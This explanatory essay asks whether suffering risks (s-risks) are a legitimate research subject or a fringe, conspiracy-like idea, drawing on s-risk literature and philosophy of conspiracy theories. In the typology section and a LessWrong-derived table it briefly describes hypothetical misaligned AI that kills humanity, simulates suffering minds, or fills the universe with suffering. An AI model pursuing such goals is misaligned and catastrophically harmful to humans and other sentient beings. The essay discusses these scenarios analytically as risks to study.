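# Are Suffering Risks a Legitimate Subject of Research or a Fringe Idea?

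## What suffering risks are and what is being judged

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible future event that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Most examples lie in the distant future and depend on technology that does not exist yet. Enormous numbers of computer systems that can feel pain might be run, or a dictatorship might become permanent and spread to other planets. A small group of researchers studies how such events could happen and how to prevent them. *S-risks*, a 2022 profile by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, put their number at fewer than 50 worldwide. Other people regard the subject as fringe speculation, and some liken the thinking behind it to a conspiracy theory.

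Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "suffering risk," a smaller problem that needs to be resolved before anyone can judge that dispute.

### Two yardsticks

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk in which Max Daniel introduced the idea to a conference audience in Boston, contains two definitions. In the talk, Daniel said an s-risk would bring severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. The note at the top of the page instead says the suffering must be significant relative to the suffering expected in the future anyway. The second wording also appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, at least in the version they last edited in August 2019. Tobias Baumann quoted both definitions in *S-risk FAQ* (2017) without remarking on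 the difference.

"Expected" future suffering is the average amount of suffering across all the ways the future might go, with each weighted by its probability. Anthony DiGiovanni explained in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, a 2023 overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, that this average includes only suffering that life from Earth may have some control over.

The two yardsticks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same future. Suppose that our descendants settle the galaxy, that they number ten million times all the people and animals who have lived so far, and that each of them suffers a hundredth as much as the average past creature did. Their total suffering would be 100,000 times all past suffering, so this civilisation would be an s-risk when measured against the past, even though life in it is fairly pleasant. It might not be one when measured against expected future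 suffering, because a forecaster who already thought such a galaxy likely would have included its suffering in the baseline. Only an event that added a good deal more suffering would then count.

Both yardsticks have problems. Past suffering is a fixed amount, though nobody can measure it, so it sets the same threshold for optimists and pessimists. But a large enough future would exceed that threshold almost automatically. Expected suffering is more useful to someone choosing between projects, since it picks out the events that would make a real difference to the total. However, this threshold depends on the forecaster, because a pessimist who already expects a great deal of suffering needs a bigger catastrophe before the term applies.

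80,000 Hours ran into the same problem when it tried to say how likely s-risks are. Its staff thought it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, and possibly vastly more than Earth has seen, because there may be so many more individuals. But people who talk about s-risks often mean only outcomes worse than human extinction, and the staff guessed that those are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction. So calling s-risks "plausible" or "wildly improbable" means little unless the speaker has picked a definition.

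Definitions also differ on whether the suffering must be severe. Daniel required severe suffering, and so did Baumann in a 2022 explanation quoted in Knutsson (2025), *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. The one-line summary from 80,000 Hours refers only to the amount of suffering, so an astronomical number of mild headaches would count. Knutsson, a philosopher who belongs to one of the specialised research groups, also raised the question of mixed futures, in which many horrible lives exist alongside many fortunate ones. Such futures generally count as s-risks if the severe suffering in them is vast. An s-risk therefore need not be a future that everyone would call bad on balance, and this causes much of the later disagreement over priorities.

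Most writers compare with past suffering, and that is the sense to assume where nobody specifies another.

### How it might happen

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted the possibilities by mechanism, and most people in the field have taken over his three types.

*Incidental* s-risks are side effects. For example, an advanced AI system trying to predict what people will do in a conflict might run a huge number of detailed simulations of them. If the simulated people are digital minds (hypothetical computer systems with experiences that can be good or bad for them), each simulation may contain real distress, and nothing in the AI's goal gives it a reason to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the word "mindcrime" for this. Whoever causes an incidental s-risk either doesn't care about the suffering or would like to avoid it but isn't willing to make the necessary sacrifices.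 Baumann's present-day model is factory farming, where misery is a by-product of the cheapest way to make meat. He does not count factory farming itself as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to exceed current levels by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). By DiGiovanni's figures, meat producers were already killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

In *agential* s-risks, someone causes the suffering deliberately. For example, one side in an escalating war might threaten to bring about the worst outcome it can unless the other yields, then carry out the threat when the other refuses. The side making the threat need not enjoy suffering, but Baumann also listed sadism, hatred between groups and the wish for revenge as possible motives. He thought malevolent people in positions of power would make all of these motives more dangerous.

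*Natural* s-risks arise without any agent causing them. For example, animals like the wild ones on Earth might starve, fall ill and eat one another on a great many planets. If humans brought them there while making those planets habitable, Baumann would class the risk as incidental instead. He considered natural s-risks the least worrying kind. Astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere, and he found little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

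The boundaries between the types are blurry. Baumann put indifference to victims under incidental s-risks, but 80,000 Hours, summarizing the same typology, listed indifference to other groups among the motives for agential ones. This matters little for research, but it matters more to anyone who wants to add up the probabilities of each type.

Baumann called these scenarios "informed guesses", offered for illustration. He thought that all of them together might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest in scenarios nobody has imagined, just as scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb. This is candid, but a critic could reasonably be uncomfortable with a category whose most important members may be ones that nobody can describe.

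Baumann argued that the idea of suffering risks does not depend on artificial intelligence, since carrying wild animals to other planets would require neither AI nor digital minds. Most examples involve digital minds because, if such minds can exist, somebody could make a great many of them.

### Extinction and suffering

The concept of existential risk, or x-risk, is older and much better known than that of s-risk. Bostrom defined an x-risk in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

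Daniel presented s-risks as the worst existential risks, using Bostrom's classification of risks by scope (how many individuals an event affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but affects very few individuals. Daniel assumed his audience would agree that the life of a hen in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better for her never to have existed, which makes it more severe than death. Extinction affects every future generation and removes everything valuable. He defined s-risks as extreme in both scope and severity. They would be roughly as severe as factory farming and could affect all sentient life in the universe.

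Suffering and extinction can occur together or apart. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page on an online forum about reasoning and AI, illustrates the combinations with examples. All of them involve a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what people want.

| | Humans go extinct | Humans do not go extinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering on a vast scale** | The AI kills everyone and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
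| **No suffering on a vast scale** | The AI kills everyone | The AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth but causes no immense suffering |

People tend to overlook the top left cell. Human extinction does not guarantee an end to suffering if whatever replaces us can produce more of it.

All four cells describe existential catastrophes, so the table leaves out s-risks that would leave humanity's prospects intact, which may well exist. Althaus and Gloor gave the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, and most people would hesitate to say that such a civilisation had lost its potential. Yet farms killing 70 billion animals a year would take more than a hundred trillion years to kill 10²⁵. A similar qualification was added to Daniel's text in June 2019, using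 the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness.

Baumann therefore drew a different table, which sorts outcomes by whether they are s-risks, x-risks, both or neither. An uncontrolled AI could be both, an empty universe is only an x-risk, and a utopia is neither. "Suffering subroutines", parts of a computer program that suffer while doing useful work for a thriving civilisation, are only an s-risk. He added that whether an s-risk is also an x-risk depends on what one means by "potential". A person who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it is free of severe suffering will call every s-risk an x-risk by definition. I don't expect anyone to settle this by arguing over the word.

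Daniel pointed out that a disaster shelter may save humanity from extinction but do nothing about the kind of future the survivors build. His toy example in the other direction was a superintelligent AI that shuts itself down after 1,000 years, which would be little help against extinction but would prevent suffering from lasting longer than that. He thought much existing work on AI safety may reduce both extinction and suffering risks, although any particular piece may be far more relevant to one than to the other.

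### Where the idea came from

Brian Tomasik, an American essayist with a background in computer science, had been publishing essays on how to reduce suffering since 2006, many of them about insects and other wild animals. In December 2011 he applied the same concern to space in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. He wrote that human values might well fail to shape space colonisation, and that even if they did shape it, colonisation seemed more likely to increase total suffering than to decrease it. He nonetheless advised people who care about reducing suffering to let others pursue their spacefaring dreams in exchange for stronger safety measures, and to try to make an intergalactic future more humane if it happens.

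In 2013 Tomasik helped found the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. In 2016 Althaus and Gloor, who credit him with essentially coining the term, set out the case for studying suffering risks. They complained that people discuss the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, and that Bostrom's definition of existential risk groups events that cause extinction with events that cause vast suffering. They wanted a separate name for the second kind so that researchers could study it on its own. By then the institute had committed itself to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness.

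As far as Daniel knew in 2017, his institute was the only organisation in its movement that explicitly focused on s-risks. Baumann then founded a second, the Center for Reducing Suffering, with the author Magnus Vinding, according to the page for Sentientism's podcast interview *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*. By April 2021, LessWrong contributors listed the two as the groups that specialise in the subject. They divide the work to some extent. According to 80,000 Hours, the Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on s-risks from AI and also makes grants, while the Center for Reducing Suffering studies practical ways to reduce s-risks and the ethical views that would give them more weight. Both were still recruiting in 2026, the first for a summer research fellowship and the second for an online course.

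The movement in question is effective altruism, whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Showing that a project is worthwhile is never enough for them, because the same money and effort might do more good elsewhere. Many effective altruists, and nearly everyone who works on s-risks, also accept some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority today. DiGiovanni separated two claims within longtermism. The moral claim is that most of the beings who matter may live in the future, and that when they live is no reason to neglect them. The factual claim is that people alive now can predictably make things better for those beings. Many doubts about s-risk research come from accepting the moral claim but doubting the factual one.

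### Four questions of legitimacy

Someone who asks whether s-risks are a "legitimate" subject could be asking any of the following.

- Is the idea free of the faults of conspiracy belief?
- Is it worth investigating?
- Does it deserve people and money ahead of other problems?
- Is it firm enough to guide policy?

The standards for researching suffering risks, funding work on them and passing laws about them differ because mistakes have different consequences, so a good case for one is not enough to justify the others. If a hypothesis turns out to be a waste of time, a few researchers have lost some years. Money that goes to the wrong cause is money another cause needed. A mistaken law affects people who never accepted any of its premises, and it can be hard to repeal.

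A conspiracy theory, in the neutral sense, is an explanation of events by a secret plot. The term is pejorative when it means an explanation of this kind held against good evidence. A typical fault is self-insulation, where believers explain away all contrary evidence and never lose confidence. Avoiding this fault isn't enough to make an idea worth funding. A man who suspects that bus timetables contain a hidden numerical pattern, looks for it openly and would give up if he found nothing is not a conspiracy theorist, but his project still doesn't deserve a grant. Conversely, a hypothesis can attract cranks and still deserve an hour of a sensible person's attention.

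Philosophers distinguish whether a hypothesis is worth investigating, which they call its pursuit-worthiness, from whether it is worth believing. It can be reasonable to investigate a hypothesis that is probably false if the stakes are high and investigating it takes few resources. Someone could therefore support research on s-risks while expecting that none will ever happen. 80,000 Hours seems to hold roughly this position. Its staff guessed that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, conceded that this is hard to know with so little research, and thought that research on how to mitigate the risks might be particularly important.

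Whether s-risks deserve priority depends on how they compare with other causes. Daniel himself rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks. The argument wrongly assumes that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks. S-risks are the worst by definition in scope and severity, but a good choice of cause also depends on how probable a risk is, how tractable it is (how much difference effort would make) and how many people already work on it. If the probability were zero, or nothing could reduce it, the badness of the outcome would be irrelevant. DiGiovanni wrote that a proponent needs three things besides the possibility of an s-risk: longtermism; the moral claim that reducing intense suffering is among the top priorities; and the strategic claim that the most effective way to do so is to aim at the worst plausible outcomes.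 A reader who doubts any of these can still think it sensible to pay a few people to study s-risks.

The Center for Reducing Suffering and 80,000 Hours differ on how much priority s-risks should get. The Center tells people who want to help others as effectively as possible to consider s-risk reduction a top priority, especially if they find it morally important or neglected. 80,000 Hours rates it "Sometimes recommended" because its staff know of fewer good opportunities there than in their top problems. This rating accepts s-risks as a subject of research but gives only qualified support for devoting resources to them.

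Policymakers also need to know whether a measure would reduce s-risks or increase them. A funder could be fully persuaded that s-risks are the most important problem in the world and still have no policy to propose. DiGiovanni, who sides with the proponents, acknowledged this difficulty. Getting AI systems to follow human values might prevent some s-risks, but it could also give a malevolent ruler control of a very powerful technology. He concluded that such work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks. He also imagined some campaigners lobbying governments against space exploration while others, who want a civilisation across the galaxy, lobby for it. To the extent that the two campaigns cancel out, both sides waste their effort and would do better to look for a compromise.

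## Whether the idea meets the definition of a conspiracy theory

People who liken s-risks to a conspiracy theory may mean that the idea is one, or only that its supporters reason like people who believe conspiracy theories. The complaint about reasoning could be fair even if no s-risk claim is a conspiracy theory. Whether any s-risk claim is one depends on the definition of the term, which philosophers have debated since the 1990s.

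### What philosophers mean by the term

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, philosophers have generally preferred a neutral sense of the term, which covers any explanation of events by a secret plot. Brian Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), which helped to start the modern debate, gives a slightly fuller definition, in which a conspiracy theory proposes to explain a historical event by the actions of a fairly small group of people who worked in secret and made a real difference to the outcome. Keeley added that one person acting alone is not a conspiracy and that the plotters need not be all-powerful. They need secrecy because they aren't, since other people would try to stop them if they acted in public.

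This neutral definition covers many widely accepted explanations. Julius Caesar's killers conspired, so the textbook account of his death is a conspiracy theory. So is the standard account of the September 11 attacks, because members of al-Qaeda planned them in secret. An explanation of how someone's friends organised her surprise party would also count, though some philosophers exclude such cases by requiring that the plotters mean harm.

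Outside philosophy, calling something a conspiracy theory usually means roughly "don't believe it". Räikkä (2023) defended such a definition in *Why a Pejorative Definition of “Conspiracy Theory” Need Not Be Unfair*. It covers explanations that refer to a real or alleged conspiracy, conflict with any generally accepted explanation, and have so little evidence behind them that experts do not regard them as interesting competitors. The claim that the first Moon landing was faked meets all three conditions. The claim that conspirators murdered the pharaoh Tutankhamun also conflicts with the official account, but Räikkä counted it as a competing theory because there are some fairly good reasons to believe it.

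David Coady, another philosopher, proposed an intermediate definition, in which a conspiracy theory is an explanation that opposes the official one at a given time. A theory can then stop being a conspiracy theory even if its claims stay the same. In 1972, anyone who suspected President Nixon's men of organising the Watergate burglary was contradicting the White House, but that explanation is now the standard account.

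Keeley was mainly interested in a narrower class that he called "unwarranted conspiracy theories", which we have no good reason to believe. They contradict an official or obvious account and rely heavily on "errant data", information that the official account leaves unexplained or that conflicts with it. His main example was the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, which killed 168 people. The official account already involves a conspiracy, because prosecutors said that Timothy McVeigh had planned the attack with two other men. Doubters asked why a man fleeing the scene would drive at eighty miles an hour in a car without licence plates, why he had given a motel his real name, and what had become of a second suspect, whom the authorities never caught despite releasing a sketch of him. One popular theory was that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms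 had been watching the plotters in the hope of a dramatic last-minute arrest, lost track of them, and then covered up its failure.

Keeley found this theory "not completely without plausibility". But he denied that errant data are damaging on their own, because some of the available data about any event will be false. M. R. X. Dentith, a philosopher who defends conspiracy theories against blanket dismissal, replied that every theory has loose ends, including conspiratorial ones. For example, some conspiracy theories about September 11 cannot explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claimed responsibility. It makes sense to compare the loose ends on both sides.

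Keeley concluded that no definition can separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance. He still thought we could eventually reject many of them, because their believers have to distrust more and more people and institutions to keep believing.

### Generalists and particularists

Philosophers have since divided into generalists, who think we may distrust conspiracy theories as a class, and particularists, who think we must judge each one on its own evidence. Most philosophers who write about the subject are particularists, as even their critics acknowledge.

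In *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2022) argued for particularism but conceded a good deal to the other side. Powerful people do conspire. Soviet officials decided the verdicts of the Moscow show trials in advance, and the US Atomic Energy Commission covered up the harm from radioactive fallout in the 1950s. If "conspiracy theory" means "unfounded accusation", people may ignore a true accusation because someone has called it a conspiracy theory.

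Dentith accepted that certain features of a theory should make us wary of it. The theory may have circulated for years without anyone finding evidence for it. It may repeat a story that has failed many times before, such as the claim that the government staged the latest mass shooting as an excuse for gun control. It may be fantastical, like the theory that lizard people from another dimension rule the world. Or it may require many plotters to keep quiet when any of them would do better by talking.

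In Dentith's view, each of these features justifies only a weak suspicion. "Unwarranted" can mean that nobody has found enough evidence for the theory yet, or that the evidence shows it to be false, and a weak suspicion supports only the first claim. Many journalists probably dismissed the early Watergate reporting on those grounds. Accusations that climate scientists exaggerate the danger have failed repeatedly, yet climate scientists could still conspire to do so tomorrow. Weak suspicions help people decide what to investigate first, since nobody has time to investigate everything, but it usually takes an investigation to turn one into a strong suspicion.

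Dentith allowed, however, that two or more warning signs together may justify a strong suspicion immediately. This is a sizeable concession, because the theories that worry generalists most tend to have several.

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher at Ghent University, offered a moderate version of generalism in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (2022). He used "conspiracy theory" in its pejorative sense and agreed that real conspiracies are common. His argument begins with a point from the philosophers David Lewis and Carol Cleland that a past event usually leaves many separate traces, and a small fraction of them is enough to work out what happened. A murderer who wipes away his fingerprints, for example, still has to remove each of his footprints separately.

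A conspiracy involves several people planning over a period of time, so it should leave more traces than a lone crime. Before September 11, the CIA and the FBI had both received signs of al-Qaeda's plans, but they failed to put them together because they were not sharing information. By the evening of the attacks, the CIA's director could tell the president who was responsible. By contrast, the theory that the US government brought down the towers with explosives requires dozens or even hundreds of people to have spent weeks preparing the buildings without any employee or visitor noticing. Thousands of motivated people have looked for proof, and none has produced an incriminating document or a confession from an accomplice.

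Just after an event, missing evidence for a conspiracy means little, because nobody has searched properly. After a long and competent search, it counts against the theory, since investigators would probably have found something if the theory were true. A believer can then give up the theory or decide that the investigators are part of the plot. But a larger plot should leave more traces, and if those are missing too, the believer needs a still larger plot. For example, the theory that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy on someone's orders requires only a few plotters at first. But official investigators concluded that Oswald acted alone, so the theory's supporters have to say that the investigators joined the cover-up, or at least ignored it, and then explain why nobody has exposed them. Boudry's rule of thumb is to reject any conspiracy hypothesis that survives only because its supporters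 make the plotters superhumanly clever and powerful.

So far this is a reason to reject old theories after a search for evidence. Boudry also wanted to justify suspicion of new ones, so he described a recipe for inventing a conspiracy theory about any event. The theorist calls the official account a cover-up, collects its loose ends and accuses somebody who benefited. If evidence is missing, the theorist says that the plotters were careful. Conspiracy theories will therefore appear whether or not anyone conspired, and the appearance of one is almost no evidence of a conspiracy.

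Suppose, using invented numbers, that one major event in a hundred has an undiscovered conspiracy behind it, and that conspiracy theories spring up after 99% of those events and 95% of all the others. Someone who hears a conspiracy theory about a major event should then raise their estimate of the probability of a real conspiracy only from 1% to about 1.04%.

Boudry pointed to disagreement among believers as another warning sign. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans thought Oswald had not acted alone in assassinating Kennedy, but when asked who else was behind it, 13% named the Mafia, 13% the federal government, 7% the CIA and 5% Cuba. If a conspiracy had really taken place, Boudry would expect separate lines of evidence to lead to the same culprits, as they did in Watergate.

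But we only know about conspiracies that somebody exposed, and many others may have succeeded completely. Boudry acknowledged this but replied that once people assume flawless plotters, no evidence could change their minds. That is a good reason not to assume flawless plotters, but it isn't evidence that there are none. Particularists have also questioned how many traces we should expect conspiracies to leave. Dentith has argued that when an institution takes part in a conspiracy, usually only a few of its members know, so fewer people could leak than critics suppose. The philosopher Lee Basham thinks the most powerful plotters are also the best at controlling information and silencing defectors. Boudry partly agreed, because he thought missing evidence counts for less in an authoritarian state, where rulers can intimidate witnesses.

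Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, argued that either side can win trivially by choosing its definition. Some conspiracy theories are obviously reasonable if the term covers any theory about a conspiracy, but none are if it covers only irrational ones. Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, answered that particularists give reasons for their definition, arguing that an inquiry into what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories should not begin with a definition that assumes something is. Räikkä thought the danger of prejudging the question was exaggerated, because scientists sometimes investigate hypotheses fairly even when they consider them implausible.

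Apart from terminology, the two sides disagree less than their names suggest. Both accept that real conspiracies happen and that some theories about them deserve suspicion. They still disagree about whether a conspiracy theory of the familiar kind deserves more than weak suspicion before anyone has examined it.

Calling an s-risk claim a conspiracy theory would therefore discredit it less than people who use the label may suppose. A particularist who accepted the label would still have to examine the evidence for the claim. Boudry's suspicion would apply only if the claim involved plotters, because his argument is about the traces that plotters leave and how easily people invent stories about them.

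### Comparing the cases

Between them, the definitions contain four features that can be checked without first deciding whether a claim is true:

- There is a past or present event to explain.
- A group brought it about in secret.
- The group had a harmful aim.
- The explanation conflicts with the accepted account.

The simplest definitions require only the event and the secret group. Philosophers add the harmful aim to exclude surprise parties, and the conflict to get closer to ordinary speech. The list omits Räikkä's requirement of weak evidence because the strength of the evidence for s-risks is disputed, and a definition shouldn't settle that.

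The table compares two familiar cases with one s-risk claim of each type.

| Claim | Event to explain? | Secret group? | Harmful aim? | Conflict with the accepted account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's men organised the Watergate burglary and hid their part in it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in 1972, no today |
| NASA faked the first Moon landing | Yes | Yes | Yes, to deceive the public | Yes |
| *Incidental:* an advanced AI might run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer | No | No | No, the suffering is a side effect | No settled account exists |
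| *Agential:* one side in a future war might carry out a threat to cause suffering on a vast scale | No | No | Yes | No settled account exists |
| *Natural:* animals might be suffering on a great many other planets | None that anyone has observed | No | No | No, since nobody has ruled it out |

The claims about Watergate and a faked Moon landing have nearly the same features, although the first is true and the second is false. These features identify a kind of explanation but are little help in judging its quality. Telling the two claims apart requires looking at the evidence, or at least at how long people have searched for it.

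S-risk claims have few of the features of a conspiracy theory. Most are conditional claims about the future. For example, if people can build digital minds, somebody builds them in enormous numbers, and whoever is in charge doesn't care how they feel, there could be suffering on a vast scale. Someone who describes an s-risk reasons from present conditions to something that might happen, often with no culprit, whereas a conspiracy theorist works backwards from a past event to the culprits.

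Natural suffering risks are a partial exception, because any animals on distant planets may already be suffering. But this claim doesn't explain anything we have observed, and nobody is alleged to be causing the suffering.

However, an idea about the future can still be a conspiracy theory. Conspiracy theorists have long warned that a secret elite intends to set up a world government, which they call the New World Order. Some also claimed that Jade Helm 15, a US military training exercise, was cover for a federal takeover of Texas. These theories concern events that had not happened, but people still call them conspiracy theories because they allege a plot already under way. Keeley's definition requires a historical event, so it would exclude them, which looks like a fault in the definition. It therefore matters more that the idea of s-risks accuses no one of plotting now than that it doesn't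 concern a past event.

### Malevolent actors

Agential s-risks come closest to the definition because they involve people who cause suffering on purpose. If a sadistic politician gained control of his country and then of very powerful technology, some of this would probably happen in secret. Boudry listed the October Revolution of 1917 as a conspiracy, along with most government putsches in the historical record. If a group seized power like this and caused an s-risk, a historian who later explained how they did it would be offering a true conspiracy theory, in the neutral sense of the term.

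Warning that people may conspire is different from accusing them of it. Machiavelli devoted a chapter of his *Discourses* to conspiracies, partly to help rulers guard against them. A bank requires two signatures on large payments because an employee might steal, and it may require a third in case two employees work together. The manager who makes these rules has not accused anyone. Someone who proposes safeguards against malevolent leaders is in much the same position, though the manager can learn from many past thefts.

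Some agential s-risks would not require a conspiracy. If a dictator decides by himself to torture his enemies, that is not a conspiracy on Keeley's definition, even if many people openly obey him. The threat in the table would fail if it stayed secret, because a threat can only influence an opponent who knows about it.

An s-risk claim would need several additions to become a conspiracy theory. One such claim is that a malicious person might one day use AI to cause immense suffering. If somebody says instead that the directors of a particular AI company are already planning this, the claim involves an existing group with a harmful aim. If the accuser adds that the directors are hiding the plan and that their published safety research is a cover for it, the claim also conflicts with the accepted account of what the company does. If the accuser then uses the plan to explain why a safety researcher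 suddenly resigned, the claim has the last feature on the list, an event to explain.

The claim that future computer systems might suffer, an example of an incidental s-risk, could also become a conspiracy theory. This would happen if someone alleged that AI companies know their present systems are suffering and have agreed to hide it. The allegation would be a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense whether or not it was true.

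Some claims fall in between, such as the claim that people with strongly sadistic traits are now seeking political office. This concerns dangerous people in the present, but it is not a conspiracy theory because it doesn't imply that they know one another or are working together. Most historians would probably not find it surprising. However, a person who expects malevolent leaders may easily start to see a group of them behind ordinary events.

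Even the accusation against the AI company would not be false just because it met the definition. A particularist would ask for documents and witnesses. Boudry would also ask how many employees had to keep quiet, how long people had been searching for evidence, and whether the accusers had begun to include the investigators in the plot. By these tests, a new accusation against three directors might remain reasonable for a while, unlike one that required a whole industry to keep quiet for twenty years.

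### Claims with no plotters can still be baseless

An s-risk claim can involve no plotters and still be a waste of time to study. As Räikkä noted, the list of implausible scientific hypotheses is endless, and researchers investigate only a small portion of them because time and money are short. S-risk claims might be among those they leave uninvestigated. Critics could argue this without mentioning conspiracies, and their criticism would be stronger than the label "conspiracy theory" because it would concern the evidence.

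S-risk claims also escape a check that conspiracy theories face. A witness or a document can contradict a false accusation about last year's events. The case against the demolition theory of September 11, for example, is strong because demolition crews would have left traces in New York, and people who badly wanted to find them did not. Nobody can search for traces of something that may happen in three hundred years, so a false claim about it may go uncorrected for the lifetime of everyone now alive.

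## Whether its supporters reason like conspiracy theorists

People who make s-risk claims could treat evidence the way believers in a faked Moon landing do, even though s-risk claims involve no plot. To judge whether they do, we need to identify the mistakes conspiracy theorists make and look for them in s-risk researchers' writing.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot lower

In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano (2021) proposed that a person holds a conspiracy theory if they believe in a conspiracy and treat the conspiracy itself as a reason to dismiss any contrary evidence they could normally come across. She called such beliefs self-insulated. By this definition, two people can believe in the same conspiracy while only one of them holds a conspiracy theory. Suppose a man thinks that acupuncture cures most common diseases and that drug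 companies have hidden the proof. If he would start to doubt this when acupuncture failed to cure his flu, Napolitano would not call his belief a conspiracy theory.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a self-insulated believer gets wrong. Suppose there is a 1% probability that a certain mayor takes bribes. Auditors go through his accounts and find nothing. The probability of a clean audit is 0.5 if he is guilty, because he may have hidden the money well. It is 0.9 if he is innocent, because auditors sometimes find something odd in honest accounts. Now imagine 10,000 mayors in this position. Of the 100 guilty ones, 50 get a clean audit, and so do 8,910 of the 9,900 innocent ones. The probability that a mayor with a clean audit is guilty is therefore 50 out of 8,960:

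(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.56%

A self-insulated believer says that of course the auditors found nothing, since the mayor covered his tracks. He treats a clean audit as equally likely whether the mayor is guilty or not, so his estimate of the probability of guilt stays at 1%. After five independent clean audits of the same quality, it should have fallen to about 0.05%.

Some believers go further and take the clean audit as proof of how far the corruption reaches. If they reverse the two figures, so that a clean audit has a probability of 0.9 if the mayor is guilty and 0.5 if the mayor is innocent, their belief in the mayor's guilt rises to about 1.8%. Napolitano doubted that this reasoning could ever make sense, because evidence that seems to count against a conspiracy is hardly more likely if the conspiracy is real.

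Sometimes a believer is right to discount evidence. If a mayor chose his own auditors, their report is very weak evidence. Keeley thought that being unfalsifiable was not necessarily a fault in a conspiracy theory, since real plotters do plant false evidence. Napolitano replied that if a theory specifies who did what, it also implies whose evidence to distrust, and evidence from everyone else still counts. For example, if officials brought down the Twin Towers with explosives, investigators should have found plenty of residue. A believer can retreat to the claim that somebody was behind the attacks and is hiding the truth. That claim is compatible with anything investigators might find, so it makes no real predictions, and there is little reason to believe it in the first place.

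Other philosophers dispute the definition. In *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, Duetz (2022) argued that it fails by Napolitano's own standards of fitting ordinary usage and helping researchers. It is also unclear how many people are self-insulated in Napolitano's sense. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that short, evidence-based conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, even among people with entrenched beliefs.

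Scientists protect their theories too. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Resisting contrary evidence becomes a fault when someone is prepared to do it indefinitely, however implausible their explanations become.

### Other habits of conspiracy believers

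Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, described four habits in a 2019 article:

- *Blanket suspicion.* Some people who deny climate change distrust the official temperature record because they suspect weather bureaus all over the world of wrongdoing.
- *Finding patterns in randomness.* Some people take the missing licence plates on Timothy McVeigh's car as proof that federal agents framed him for the Oklahoma City bombing.
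- *Incoherence.* The same person may insist that nobody can measure global temperature and that the world has been cooling for ten years.
- *Self-sealing.* When investigators clear climate scientists of misconduct, believers conclude that somebody rigged the investigation.

*The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (Lewandowsky and Cook, 2020) extends the list to seven. It adds that conspiracy theorists always assume evil motives and see themselves as both heroes and victims of persecution. It also notes that they may abandon a particular claim when it becomes untenable while remaining certain that "something must be wrong".

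Lewandowsky reported that untrained judges have used such criteria to distinguish scientific criticism from conspiracist writing. He also suggested, more controversially, that the criteria help show whether a theory is true. He pointed out that journalists and whistleblowers exposed many real conspiracies, such as the Iran-Contra affair, by ordinary methods. But a careless thinker can be right by luck. We should trust someone with these habits less, but we can still check their claim.

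### Comparisons with belief in human-level AI

Critics have mostly directed the comparison with conspiracy theories at belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do roughly whatever a human brain can do. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an MIT Technology Review article, Will Douglas Heaven (2025) listed three ingredients of a conspiracy theory: enough flexibility for people to keep believing after a disappointment, the promise of a better future for those who uncover hidden truths, and an offer of salvation from the horrors of this world. He thought AGI had just about all of them.

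Heaven observed that people can't agree on what AGI is. He also noted that when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in summer 2025, they postponed their predictions instead of doubting that AGI was attainable. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told him about a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided the dead must have done something wrong.

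The two cases differ more than this suggests. A death disproves a claim to immortality, but one disappointing product is only weak evidence that nobody will ever build AGI. Someone who moves a prediction from 2028 to 2030 has changed their mind a little, which may be all that weak evidence justifies. Someone who postponed the date every year for thirty years without becoming less confident would be a better example of what worried Heaven.

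Heaven conceded that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy and that its believers do not publicly accuse a secret elite of holding it back. He also quoted David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who thinks AGI may be about five years away. Krueger called the charge "completely backwards" because he sees the belief that AGI won't happen as the article of faith.

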